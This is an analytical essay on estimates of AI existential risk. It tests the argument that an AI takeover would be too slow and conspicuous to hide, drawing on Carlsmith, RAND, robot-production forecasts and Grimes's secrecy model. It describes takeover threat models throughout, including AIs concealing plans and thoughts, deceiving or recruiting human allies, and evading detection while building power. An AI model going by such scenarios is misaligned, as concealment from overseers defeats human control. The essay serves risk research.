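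To get to 50 percent, a person also has to be pessimistic about alignment. In Carlsmith's scheme, that means roughly doubling the probability of premise 3, that dangerous agents are much easier to build than safe ones and look good enough to use. Carlsmith gave that premise 40 percent partly because "50 years is a long time to make progress". Capable agents arrived within about five years after he wrote that, so anyone who raises the probabilities of premises 1 and 2 has some reason to raise that of premise 3 too.

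Pessimism about alignment is not enough by itself to reach 50 percent either. With premise 5 at 40 percent, the total cannot pass 40 percent even if every other premise is certain. Anyone who gives this kind of catastrophe a 50 percent chance must therefore think that an AI that starts seizing power on a large scale is more likely than not to succeed.

How much of the gap each disagreement explains depends on which premise is changed first. Starting from 10 percent, making premise 5 certain adds 15 percentage points, and doubling premise 3 then adds 25. In the opposite order, doubling premise 3 adds 10 points and making premise 5 certain adds 30. Because the premises multiply, raising either one adds more when the other is already high. For example, doubts about alignment matter more to people who already think that an AI would win.

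### An estimate of 2.6 percent

A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog made a similar calculation in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and arrived at a much lower figure. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a long rebuttal by an alignment researcher who shares the book's pessimism, sets out the five ways in which he thinks humanity might escape:

- People never build AI that could plausibly decide to seize power (10 percent).
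- Ordinary training makes such AI safe enough (70 percent).
- If it does not, researchers find better methods and developers use them (70 percent).
- If alignment fails, people catch the AIs doing something frightening, shut them down and ban them worldwide (60 percent).
- If that fails too, AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20 percent).

The chance that all five escapes fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6 percent. The covert-action argument belongs with the last two. Dropping both of those would raise Bentham's Bulldog's estimate only to about 8 percent, a factor of 3, while dropping his two hopes for alignment instead would raise it to 29 percent, a factor of 11. Most of his optimism comes from his view that AIs probably will not want to take over, though he also thinks they would have trouble hiding.

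The 2.6 percent covers only misaligned AI. He adds 8 percent for people using AI to cause a comparable disaster, for a total of roughly 10 percent. About three-quarters of that risk comes from misuse, which doesn't depend on whether a misaligned AI could keep its plans secret.

The rebuttal disputes the 60 percent chance of a shutdown by listing five things that would all have to happen. The AI must be frightening, and people must notice, band together, win, and then keep a more or less permanent ban on a technology that already exists. At 80 percent each, the chance of all five is about one in three. This is a fair criticism, because noticing a dangerous AI is only an early part of stopping it. But using one in three instead of 60 percent raises the total only from 2.6 to 4.4 percent, because the hopes for alignment have already made the total small.

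A second criticism in the rebuttal is that Bentham's Bulldog counts the difficulty of hiding twice. One reason he gives for thinking that AI might be unable to win is that it would need to run experiments too conspicuous to conceal. But he considers this only after assuming that people have failed to catch the AI or failed to ban it. If the experiments would expose the AI, that is a reason to expect people to catch it, and it belongs in the 60 percent.

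### Two estimates built differently

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, calculated her own figure for a 2023 talk. She treated thinking as a resource that AI will soon produce in vast amounts, and asked how much of it would serve bad goals. By her guesses, more of the world's thinking would serve bad goals than good ones in 27 percent of possible futures.

Grace lowered this to 18 percent for two reasons. AIs with different bad goals might get in each other's way, and power doesn't come only from thinking, since people could still own the property and collect the income. On the morning of the talk, her total for all scenarios was 19 percent, and she said she might change it the next day. She did not include a chance that people would discover a secret plan. A moderately high estimate can therefore come from a calculation that leaves out the covert-action argument.

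In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent, and thinks that what people do over the next two to ten years will decide whether it happens. This outcome is stricter than Carlsmith's, since everyone has to die. Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, after working at OpenAI and DeepMind.

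According to a summary of the essay in *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving thinks an AI could kill everyone with only four skills: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts from people, and planning and coordinating with other agents. He considers these very close to what AI companies already train for, and he sees concealment becoming more common in the most capable models. He therefore disputes the covert-action argument fairly directly. None of the four skills involves building factories or armies. An AI that can persuade people to act for it might need many fewer visible machines of its own, although somebody would still have to do the physical work.

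Irving also doubts that alignment will hold. *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* summarises an interview in which he points out that all the evidence about AI behaviour comes from models that are still below human level in important respects. He expects a significant change once models surpass the people supervising them, and existing experiments stop being informative at that point. He also considers gathering resources and keeping options open ordinary parts of good planning, so training a model to plan better could strengthen some of the behaviour that people fear. He is thus pessimistic both about alignment and about whether large-scale action would be noticed, as someone at 50 percent would have to be in Carlsmith's scheme.

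Irving uses 50 percent to convey that several basic debates about AI remain unresolved. He claims no precision for the figure and did not reach it by multiplying premises. Part of the difference between his estimate and Carlsmith's may therefore come from how they turn uncertainty into a number. Someone who is unsure about a question will naturally say 50 percent, but if they split it into five uncertain parts that must all be true and give each one 50 percent, they will end up at about 3 percent.

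### Does multiplying many steps make the answer too low?

Yudkowsky calls this danger the multiple-stage fallacy. In the rebuttal to Bentham's Bulldog, the fallacy has three parts. People don't adjust their estimates for later steps enough when they assume the earlier ones have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so almost anything looks unlikely if it has enough steps.

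Failing to update can roughly halve an estimate. Suppose that dangerous AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to manage, and that each of Carlsmith's premises 3, 4 and 5 has an 80 percent chance of being true in the hard case and a 20 percent chance in the easy case. All three then hold 51 percent of the time in the hard case and about 1 percent of the time in the easy case, which averages to 26 percent. Someone who gives every premise 50 percent and multiplies gets 12.5 percent, because that calculation ignores the premises' tendency to be true or false together.

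Multiplying the premises' probabilities works if each one assumes that the earlier premises are true. If premise 3 is true, AI is probably hard to manage, so premise 4 should get 68 percent instead of 50. If premise 4 is true as well, premise 5 should get 76 percent. Multiplying 50, 68 and 76 percent gives the correct 26 percent. But few people can imagine a world in which two alarming things have already happened and estimate how likely a third would be.

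Carlsmith raises the same three worries about his own report. He accepts that catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises are false, so the product of their probabilities is a lower bound, and he would add a percentage point or two. To check whether the number of premises was pushing the result down, he rewrote the argument with three premises instead of six and gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent. The product was again about 5 percent. He does not think this proves much, because he was already used to his six-premise answer.

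He also defends the method because a short argument can hide how many things have to be true, and some outcomes do depend on many conditions. Bentham's Bulldog similarly argues that people often err in the other direction, by finding a detailed story more believable than the probabilities of its parts justify.

The rebuttal shows that splitting a forecast into steps can make doom look likely as easily as unlikely. To survive superintelligence for the next hundred years, humanity has to survive each year. Someone with no particular view about a year such as 2093 might think a 99 percent chance of surviving it is a modest guess. Multiplying a hundred such guesses gives a 37 percent chance of survival and a 63 percent chance of doom. Careless guessing at each step biases the answer, and the direction of the bias depends on whether the steps lead to disaster or to safety.

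The main risk for the covert-action argument is that the 40 percent estimate for premise 5 is too low. The premise describes a world in which capable AIs are already misaligned, developers have deployed them anyway, earlier warnings have failed, and the damage has passed a trillion dollars. A reader who thinks of today's governments and AI systems may find 40 percent about right, but much too low after picturing that world properly. If the right figure is 70 percent, the obstacles under premise 5 justify a factor of only about 1.4, and the rest of the factor of 2.5 comes from not picturing that world properly.

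### Other routes to a moderate number

Hope for alignment is the most obvious rival explanation. In Carlsmith's estimate, it lowers the risk at least as much as the obstacles to a takeover do. Premises 3 and 4, which concern whether dangerous agents are built, deployed and do serious harm, together reduce the risk by a factor of 3.8, compared with 2.5 for premise 5. The difference is much larger in Bentham's Bulldog's estimate. Someone who is fairly hopeful about alignment can reach 10 percent even if they expect a takeover attempt to succeed. For example, a 12 percent chance that a misaligned AI makes a serious attempt and an 85 percent chance that the attempt succeeds give a risk of about 10 percent.

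An estimate can also be low because it covers a short period. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent covers only the next decade. If the risk were exactly 10 percent in every decade, it would come to 41 percent over fifty years (1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41), which would explain most of the gap without any disagreement about AI. But the risk may be highest when AI first surpasses people. Later decades might then add little, and a ten-year estimate could include nearly all of the risk.

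People who look only a few years ahead don't always give moderate answers either. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris as putting the risk at "maybe 20%" within a single year. That figure is for misaligned AI disrupting normal life, whether by death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war, so it covers much more than extinction. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Paul Christiano opened his November 2026 lectures in Toronto by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". His 2023 estimate of about 20 percent had no such deadline.

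Geoffrey Hinton lowered his estimate from above 50 percent to between 10 and 20 percent out of deference to other people's views, so deference can cover most of the gap without any argument about what an AI could hide. Carlsmith made a similar allowance. He suspects that very specific stories about the future usually turn out wrong, and that he worries more than he should because most of his friends and colleagues worry too. He tried to include both doubts in his probabilities, so even his 40 percent for premise 5 is partly the result of a general discount for them.

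A person can also arrive at 10 percent by averaging two views of the world. Suppose someone gives a 15 percent chance to a gloomy view, on which the risk is 60 percent, and an 85 percent chance to a reassuring view, on which it is 1 percent. The average is

0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.01 ≈ 0.10

Neither view on its own implies a risk near 10 percent. The reassuring view might rest on the covert-action argument, but it might instead rest on the belief that AI systems will never have goals of their own. Someone undecided between the two views could also change their estimate sharply for reasons unrelated to hiding. If they learned something about how AIs form goals that was five times as likely under the gloomy view as under the reassuring one, they would raise the gloomy view's chance of being right from 15 to 47 percent, and their estimate of extinction risk would rise from 10 to 29 percent.

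### Whether people who give estimates use the argument

Some evidence suggests that AI experts hold two such views. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics, and found that their beliefs formed two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a tool that its users can control. They tend to think that future AIs will lack goals, that talk of catastrophe is overstated, and that people can switch off an AI that misbehaves. People in the other cluster expect advanced AIs to behave like agents and develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

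Field asked respondents how much they agreed with nine statements, none of which was about how long a takeover would take or whether an AI could conceal one. The closest was "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", which is about stopping an AI more than detecting what it is doing. Thirty-five percent agreed. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93, people in industry 2.71, and AI safety researchers 1.29.

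The answers suggest that people who trust the off switch usually also believe that AI will have no goals that conflict with ours. The covert-action argument gives a different reason for calm, because it applies even to a hostile AI. The safety researchers' low score also makes it unlikely that those who give moderate estimates do so because they think an AI would be easy to stop. However, safety researchers made up only about a tenth of a small sample, and only about one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied. Respondents who doubted the off switch could also have rejected the word "always" while still thinking that people would probably stop an AI.

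Field drew the nine statements from 42 earlier interviews in which AI experts had responded to the standard arguments for existential risk, using a language model to extract the main objections and then rewording the top nine. The difficulty of acting in secret is not among them, which suggests that few of the experts raised it unprompted. This is weak evidence, because the language model could have grouped such remarks with the objection about switching AIs off.

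Some writers rest their case on this argument, but they don't seem to be the ones who estimate 10 percent. Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science-fiction writer, accepts in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that machines could surpass the best humans at almost everything. But Kaveh argues that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, and that a coordinated global operation could not escape detection. Kaveh therefore concludes that human extinction caused by AI is highly unrealistic in the foreseeable future. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, similarly argues that seizing military power is much harder than many safety researchers suggest, and would prefer that they focus on dangers well short of a takeover.

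Someone as confident as Kaveh would put premise 5 far below Carlsmith's 40 percent. If premises 1 and 2 are certain and Carlsmith's other values are unchanged, a 4 percent chance that an AI's bid for power succeeds gives a total risk of about 1 percent. The same calculation gives 10 percent only if the chance of success is about 40 percent. Someone who stops at 10 percent because of the covert-action argument must therefore find it persuasive enough to make failure more likely than success, but still expect it to be wrong quite often.

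## How long large-scale action would take

Kaveh is confident that AI will not wipe out humanity, largely because of step 2 of the covert-action argument, which claims that large-scale change takes time. If Kaveh is right, a hostile AI would need years to do the work, and people could interrupt it. Estimates of the time needed depend mostly on whether the AI has to build its own industry or can use the industry people already run.

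### Why intelligence does not remove physical delays

Kaveh complains that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on how a misaligned superintelligence could arise, then two or three vague paragraphs on how it kills everyone. Kaveh thinks they treat the physical world like a computer that a clever hacker can break into. In these scenarios, the superintelligence can copy the world's supply chains overnight, predict unpredictable events, and strike everywhere at once without anyone noticing its preparations.

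Kaveh replies that a machine civilisation needs an enormous amount of material, and hauling it across the globe takes a long time. An AI that cannot rely on the present supply chains has to duplicate them, which means more hauling and building. The world is also partly unpredictable, so even a cleverer AI, which would waste less time, would have to try things out and wait for results.

Kaveh blames some of the confusion on a comparison with chess. Someone who plays a much stronger opponent can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them, and some AI safety writers reason the same way about superintelligence. But chess moves take effect immediately and require no materials. This is a fair objection to treating intelligence as a substitute for materials. However, a better planner can also look for a plan that needs fewer materials, so the strength of the objection depends on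 which plan Kaveh has in mind.

The main target is the scenario in *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) offered as their best guess about how superhuman AI might arrive and what would follow. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and wrote one hopeful ending and one disastrous one. In the disastrous ending, a superintelligence called Consensus-1 covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels until people are in its way. Wennerberg quotes the passage set in 2030, in which it kills most people within hours with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones.

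Kaveh disputes the part of the story headed "2030: Takeover", doubting that the build-out could get that far by 2030 and that an AI could prepare a synchronised worldwide attack without detection. Kaveh also questions why it would want to kill everyone. "Overnight" is an unfair description of this scenario, because Kokotajlo and colleagues allow about three years between superhuman AI and the killing. The factories in the scenario also spread with human permission, so only the attack itself has to be secret.

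*AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026) gives more exact examples of delay, drawn from geohot's experience making hardware at comma, a company whose product is about as complex as a mobile phone. Cheap shipping from China takes three weeks, though a rich AI could pay for air freight. A chip takes three months to make, and geohot sees no similar way to speed that up. People are barely involved, so replacing them with something faster would save almost no time.

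In *Superhuman Hardware Design Is The Easy Part*, Keil (2026) expects AI to surpass human hardware engineers soon but thinks that turning designs into objects will still be hard. Parts can each match their drawings and still not fit together, because small errors add up. In 2006, SpaceX had to delay a rocket test on a Pacific island because it lacked a capacitor, a tiny electrical component, and the only shop with one in stock was roughly 6,000 miles away.

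Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, thinks physical limits will slow AI research too. InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an interview with him, reports his view that OpenAI was short of chips for experiments, not of researchers. He estimates that researchers now get about 35 percent of the possible value from those chips, and that full automation could raise this to 90 percent. That would be a one-time gain of about 2.6 times, after which hardware would again limit progress. McGrew adds that even an AI able to design a structure around the sun would need bulldozers before it could build a bulldozer factory, though people on Earth already own many bulldozers and rent them out.

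### Thinking speed and building speed

Work that needs no new materials can go extremely fast. For example, 10,000 AI agents working on a mathematical problem for four days would put in more than a hundred years of work.

By geohot's figure, making a single chip takes more than 20 times as long as those four days. The mathematics can go faster partly because a computer can check a proof without a physical test. An engineer who redesigns a rocket valve has to make and test it, perhaps several times.

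Suppose a plan would take people eight years of research and design and two years of building and testing. At 10,000 times human thinking speed, MIRI's figure for a superintelligence, the research and design would take seven hours, but the building and testing would still take two years. To finish much sooner, the AI would have to find a plan that needs less building or learn more from each test. Kaveh's argument is therefore strong against a plan that is mostly construction, like the one in *AI 2027*, but much weaker against one that consists mainly of hacking and persuading people.

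### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND, an American research organisation with a long history in nuclear strategy, studied the most demanding goal, human extinction, in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and counted only complete extinction as success.

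The team looked at nuclear war, pandemics and climate change:

- **Nuclear war** would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads.
- **An engineered pandemic** was a plausible extinction threat. But a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the population. The AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
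- **Ordinary climate change** would leave people somewhere to live, perhaps near the poles. Far more potent greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to arrange their production on an industrial scale and evade international monitoring.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it adopted extinction as an objective, gained control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuaded people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and could carry on without human support. It would need this last ability because killing the survivors would take further work after society had begun to collapse. The team thought that someone could plausibly build an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally, so they judged extinction very hard but not impossible.

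The remaining routes partly support Kaveh's view. Vermeer says none of them could happen by accident and each would be immensely challenging. They involve either industrial production or follow-up operations in places where people are hiding, and both take time.

But much of the difficulty lies in killing the last small fraction of humanity, which an AI might not need to do. A nuclear war that left a hundred million scattered survivors would count as a failure in RAND's study. Yet the AI might have taken permanent control if it still had working machines and the survivors had no government or industry. The study is better evidence about literal extinction than about disempowerment, which many p(doom) estimates include. The team also concentrated on familiar threats and left out molecular factories like those in Yudkowsky and Soares's story.

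### Running power stations and chip factories without people

Even an AI with no interest in hunting survivors depends on people for power, chips and repairs, so its ability to carry on without them matters. This dependence is the main reason to think that extinction would require building a large amount of infrastructure first.

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the pseudonymous blogger apxhard thinks the constraint would deter even an AI that cared only about making paperclips. Such an AI would have to replace everything it depends on at once, without being certain that it understood the system it was replacing, and a mistake would destroy it. It would run much less risk, apxhard argues, by helping humanity to thrive.

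This argument's weak point is its assumption that the replacement has to happen all at once. An AI could put robots to work in power stations while the human staff were still there, see what went wrong, and fix it. It could do the same in mines and chip factories for years. Each success would lower the risk of doing without people. So the constraint gives an AI a strong reason to be patient, but it gives a reason to keep people alive only until robots can reliably do their work.

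The AI would also need much less than today's whole economy. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, worked out what an economy would contain if it existed only to grow and needed no human workers. It would need machines that can do construction, machining and assembly, but it wouldn't need AI that can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters.

Some of the replacement could come after the attack. Suppose that robots could keep the electricity on but could not yet make chips, and that 10 percent of the remaining chips failed each year. About half would still work after six and a half years (0.9^6.5 ≈ 0.5), which might be long enough to finish a chip factory. This would be a serious gamble, since one prolonged power failure could ruin the plan. But an AI might be able to attack with only enough robots to keep the existing machines running and build the rest of a machine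 economy in time.

### How fast robots could build robots

The time needed to build a robot workforce depends on how quickly robots and factories can produce more of themselves. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates how long it would take to double the number of robots once AI can control them as well as people control their own bodies.

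Davidson and Hadshar begin with existing factories. American manufacturers own physical capital worth about twice the value they add in a year. If all the value added went into new factories and machines, that capital would double in about two years. Factories that ran day and night under very capable AI managers could be more productive, so Davidson and Hadshar lower their estimate to a year or less.

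Their second method starts with a single humanoid robot that costs about $100,000. If it works around the clock and twice as productively as an average labourer, it does about $240,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in five months. But the robots would soon need new factories, which usually take one or two years to build. After allowing for this and for cheaper labour, Davidson and Hadshar again estimate about a year. They give the result as "on the order of a year" in their main text but "a few years" at the end of an appendix.

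Binder reaches a similar figure from better data. He used US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. From these he calculated how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and its output went into making more machines. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If half the output went to people instead, doubling would take 20 months. He assumed no new technology and no superintelligence, so a very capable AI might make the economy grow faster.

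Today's robot industry is a long way from that. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that production doubles about every three years, and forecasts that output will stay close to this trend until new factories open. Most components are not in short supply, but a shortage of precision gears currently limits potential production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times what companies make now.

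| What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Robots in the world, most recent doubling (Davidson and Hadshar) | 6 years |
| Robot production today (Epoch AI) | About 3 years |
| Electricity generation after AGI arrives (Binder) | About 4 years, then 2 |
| Output of a fully automated economy (Binder) | About 1 year, or well under 2 with construction delays |
| The first robots that can build more robots (Davidson and Hadshar) | About 1 year |
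| The same, after great improvements in technology (Davidson and Hadshar) | Days or weeks |

The last row is based partly on biology. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so physics allows complex things with brains to multiply that fast. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to approach such speeds because industries get better at making things as they make more of them. They estimate from the record of other industries that the growth rate of robots would double after every one to five doublings in their number.

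Suppose an AI starts with 500,000 robots and builds up to about 500 million, a thousand times as many. That takes ten doublings. The table shows how long the build-out would take at different rates of improvement, if the first doubling takes one or two years.

| Growth rate doubles after | First doubling takes 1 year | First doubling takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
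| Every 3 doublings | 5.4 years | 10.8 years |
| Every 5 doublings | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| Never | 10 years | 20 years |

Most of the wait comes early. In the 5.4-year case, the AI has only four million robots after three years, then gains the other 496 million in less than two and a half. Doubling times of days or weeks therefore do little to shorten a build-out that must start from ordinary factories. An AI might learn more from each robot than people would, and if it learned eight times as much, the 5.4 years would fall by half. It could avoid most of the wait only by inventing something that multiplies quickly from the start, such as working nanotechnology. Davidson and Hadshar mention this possibility but treat nanotechnology as the last stage of an industrial explosion, after robot factories.

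The estimates suggest that Kaveh is right about the date in *AI 2027*. On Binder's figures, three years would not be enough to double the supply of electricity, let alone to cover the prairies with factories. Consensus-1 would need, very early on, technology far beyond what Binder assumes. But the same estimates count against the second half of Kaveh's title, *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, because they make a build-out on that scale look feasible within a decade or two of capable AI. Hauling the materials does not seem to prevent it. Binder finds that mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so even much more expensive minerals would barely slow growth.

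### Many copies, hired people and existing factories

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, argues that AIs could defeat humanity without superintelligence or exotic technology, because there could be so many of them. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assuming human-level AI arrives around 2036, he estimates that the computers used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is more than a thousand times Google's staff, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

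Each copy could do any job a person can do remotely. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run on less hardware, so there could soon be billions of them. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

The copies would still need a place where people couldn't switch them off. Karnofsky thinks they could recruit human allies by deceiving them, threatening them, or honestly promising to treat them well after the takeover. The allies could rent buildings and servers in their own names. A fairly small site could house very many AIs, which could develop weapons, set up factories or break into the computers that control other people's equipment.

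Hundreds of millions of copies of an AI would not make a boat go faster or a chip finish sooner. But Karnofsky's AIs have much less to build than Consensus-1, because they need servers, money and some means of force, which people already make. An AI that can buy a machine part does not have to duplicate the supply chain behind it. This is the best answer to Kaveh's point about supply chains, provided the AI intends to leave people alive and working, at least for a while.

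Davidson and Hadshar's work suggests that hired people could also achieve more under an AI's direction. In the first stage of their industrial explosion, an AI watches workers through phones or other sensors they carry and gives each of them instructions. They estimate that better workers would double physical output, better-run firms would triple it, and moving people from office jobs to manual ones would double it again, for roughly a tenfold increase in total. That estimate seems high, because much of industry consists of waiting for machines and chemical processes that better instructions cannot speed up. But this stage requires no robots, so it could start as soon as an AI could give good enough instructions.

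Using existing industry could cut the AI's execution time from years to months, which greatly raises its chance of success in the timing model.

### Disruption, disempowerment and extinction

Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Dario Amodei warned in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. This could be a forecast of when AIs will be capable of doing so, or an estimate of how long a swarm of them would need to do it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AIs within 6 to 12 months, which is a forecast of when it might happen, not how long it would take.

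Christiano's forecast still implies that an AI could start and complete a takeover within a year. Under all the estimates of robot production, an AI would need longer than that to build an independent economy. A takeover that fast would have to rely on existing servers, weapons and workers, and people would probably still be alive when it succeeded.

The time needed therefore depends on the outcome. The times in the table are rough judgements based on the evidence in this section.

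| Outcome | Physical work needed | Likely execution time |
|---|---|---|
| Severe disruption, such as the loss of the internet | Very little | Days to months |
| Disempowerment, with people still doing the physical work | Secure servers and some means of force | Months to a few years |
| Extinction, with the AI surviving | Robots that can run power, repairs and eventually chip-making | Several years to two decades |
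| Extinction, with no concern for the AI's survival | A weapon that reaches everyone | Possibly months, but RAND's team found it very hard |

An AI could attack computer networks as fast as it can copy and run software. The attack could do enormous damage without ending human control, because people could disconnect machines and rebuild networks. So on either reading, Amodei's warning is about something that could begin a takeover but would not complete one by itself.

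Physical delays protect people least against disempowerment. An AI that controls weapons, money or governments can leave people to run the power stations, so the maintenance constraint does not apply. It can build its robots later, when nobody can stop it. Kaveh's argument and RAND's study are both about extinction, so they should be much less reassuring to someone whose p(doom) includes disempowerment than to someone who counts only extinction.

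Extinction probably takes longest, but its last stages can be quick. In *AI 2027*, the factories and robots take years to build, but most people then die within hours. People can stop the attack during those years only if they know what the factories are for, or refuse to let an AI run so many of them. If an AI has already taken control by other means, it has as long as it needs to build its robots. The isolated survivors RAND describes might then hold out for decades without another chance to stop the AI.

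## How hard large-scale action is to hide

An AI would probably need months to disempower humanity, and years to build an economy that runs without people. The delay helps people only if they discover the attempt before the point of no return, as step 3 of the covert-action argument assumes. They have to notice that something is odd, trace it to an AI, and recognise that the AI is hostile rather than malfunctioning or obeying a criminal.

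People can notice something odd years before they understand it. In April 1979, more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk died of anthrax. Western intelligence agencies soon suspected an accident at a secret weapons laboratory, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, an explanation that some Western scientists found plausible. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

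Full detection requires people to notice that something is happening, identify an AI as the cause, and recognise its intent. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier steps succeed, should expect full detection only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

### How long a secret lasts when many people know it

The belief that big plots cannot stay secret has some mathematical support. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled how long a group can keep a secret, mainly to test claims such as that NASA faked the moon landings. Each person who knows has a small chance *p* per year of exposing the secret, on purpose or by accident, and a single leak ends it. If *N* people know, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

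φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

and the chance that the secret has come out after *t* years is

*L* = 1 − exp(−φ*t*)

This version assumes that the number of people stays the same. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaces φ*t* with the integral of φ over time, because the original formula was wrong for groups that shrink as members die. The results for groups of constant size did not change.

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders exposed. The PRISM surveillance programme of America's National Security Agency (NSA) involved at most 30,000 people and stayed secret for about six years. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis for 25 years, involved at most 6,700 people. Misleading forensic work at the FBI involved at most 500 people and continued for six years after the agency learned of the problem. Grimes assumed that each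 secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. PRISM gives the lowest leak rate, 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ per person per year, or about four leaks a year for every million people who know. The FBI case gives a rate 60 times as high.

For the moon landings, Grimes used the lowest rate and NASA's 411,000 workers in 1965. The yearly chance of a leak is then

φ = 1 − (1 − 0.00000409)^411,000 ≈ 0.81

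and the chance that the hoax has come out passes 95 percent after 3.68 years. If anything, this is too slow. The formula uses a yearly probability as if it were a rate, so it never allows more than one expected leak a year, however many people know. Multiplying *N* by *p* directly gives 1.7 expected leaks a year, and the hoax reaches 95 percent in 1.8 years.

Under the same model, a plot with few human members is unlikely to leak. If ten people know about an AI's plan for five years, the chance that one of them exposes it is about 0.02 percent at the lowest leak rate and 1.2 percent at the highest. Grimes counts only people who know enough to give the secret away, so a thousand employees who think they work for an ordinary company would not raise that chance.

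It is unclear whether the AI's own copies should count as potential leakers. Holden Karnofsky imagines hundreds of millions of them working together. If each were as likely to leak as an NSA employee, a hundred million copies would produce about 400 leaks a year. But the insiders in Grimes's three cases objected to what their colleagues were doing, and copies of one AI might all have the same aims. They could still make mistakes, and identical copies might make the same mistake many times.

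Grimes acknowledges that the model also leaves out discovery by outsiders. That is the main way people would find out what an AI with few human helpers was doing.

### Three large secrets

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual example of a huge secret that held. The Soviet biological weapons programme was smaller but lasted much longer, in violation of a treaty the Soviet Union had signed in 1972. In the SolarWinds intrusion, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software, and about 18,000 organisations installed the update. The last column of the table applies Grimes's formula with his lowest leak rate.

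| Secret | People involved | How long it lasted | How it came out | Chance of a leak by then, on Grimes's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About 130,000 at its peak | About 3 years | Spies told the Soviet Union, and President Truman told the public | 71% |
| Soviet biological weapons programme | 30,000 or more | About 16 years | A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 | 84% |
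| SolarWinds intrusion | Perhaps 1,000, by Microsoft's estimate | About 15 months | A security company investigated a theft of its own tools | 0.5% |

The two government programmes stayed secret longer than the formula predicts, though not absurdly so. Most workers on the Manhattan Project did not know what they were making. If only 5,000 people understood its purpose, the chance of a leak within three years drops from 71 to 6 percent. The risk of a leak therefore depends more on how many people know the secret than on how many work on the project.

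The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov also noticed in 1942 that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that they were working on a bomb. But Germany and Japan, which had the strongest reasons to stop the project, did not learn what it was. The covert-action argument therefore requires detection by people who can do something about it, not just by someone.

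SolarWinds is the closest of the three to the early stages of an AI takeover, because the work was done on computers and needed no factories. The formula gives a one in 200 chance of an insider leak, and no insider leaked. Outsiders still found the intrusion, but only after it had reached several American government agencies. A cybersecurity company that was among the victims found it after staff noticed an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account. Thousands of other organisations had installed the same compromised update months earlier without noticing anything wrong.

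### The secrets nobody found

These comparisons can include only secrets that eventually came out, so they underestimate how long secrets last on average.

The error can be large. Suppose 100 groups start keeping secrets at the same time, and each secret has about a 2 percent chance per year of coming out. After ten years, about 18 of them are public. Those 18 lasted an average of about five years, so a historian who knew only about them might conclude that secrets usually last five years, when the true average is 50.

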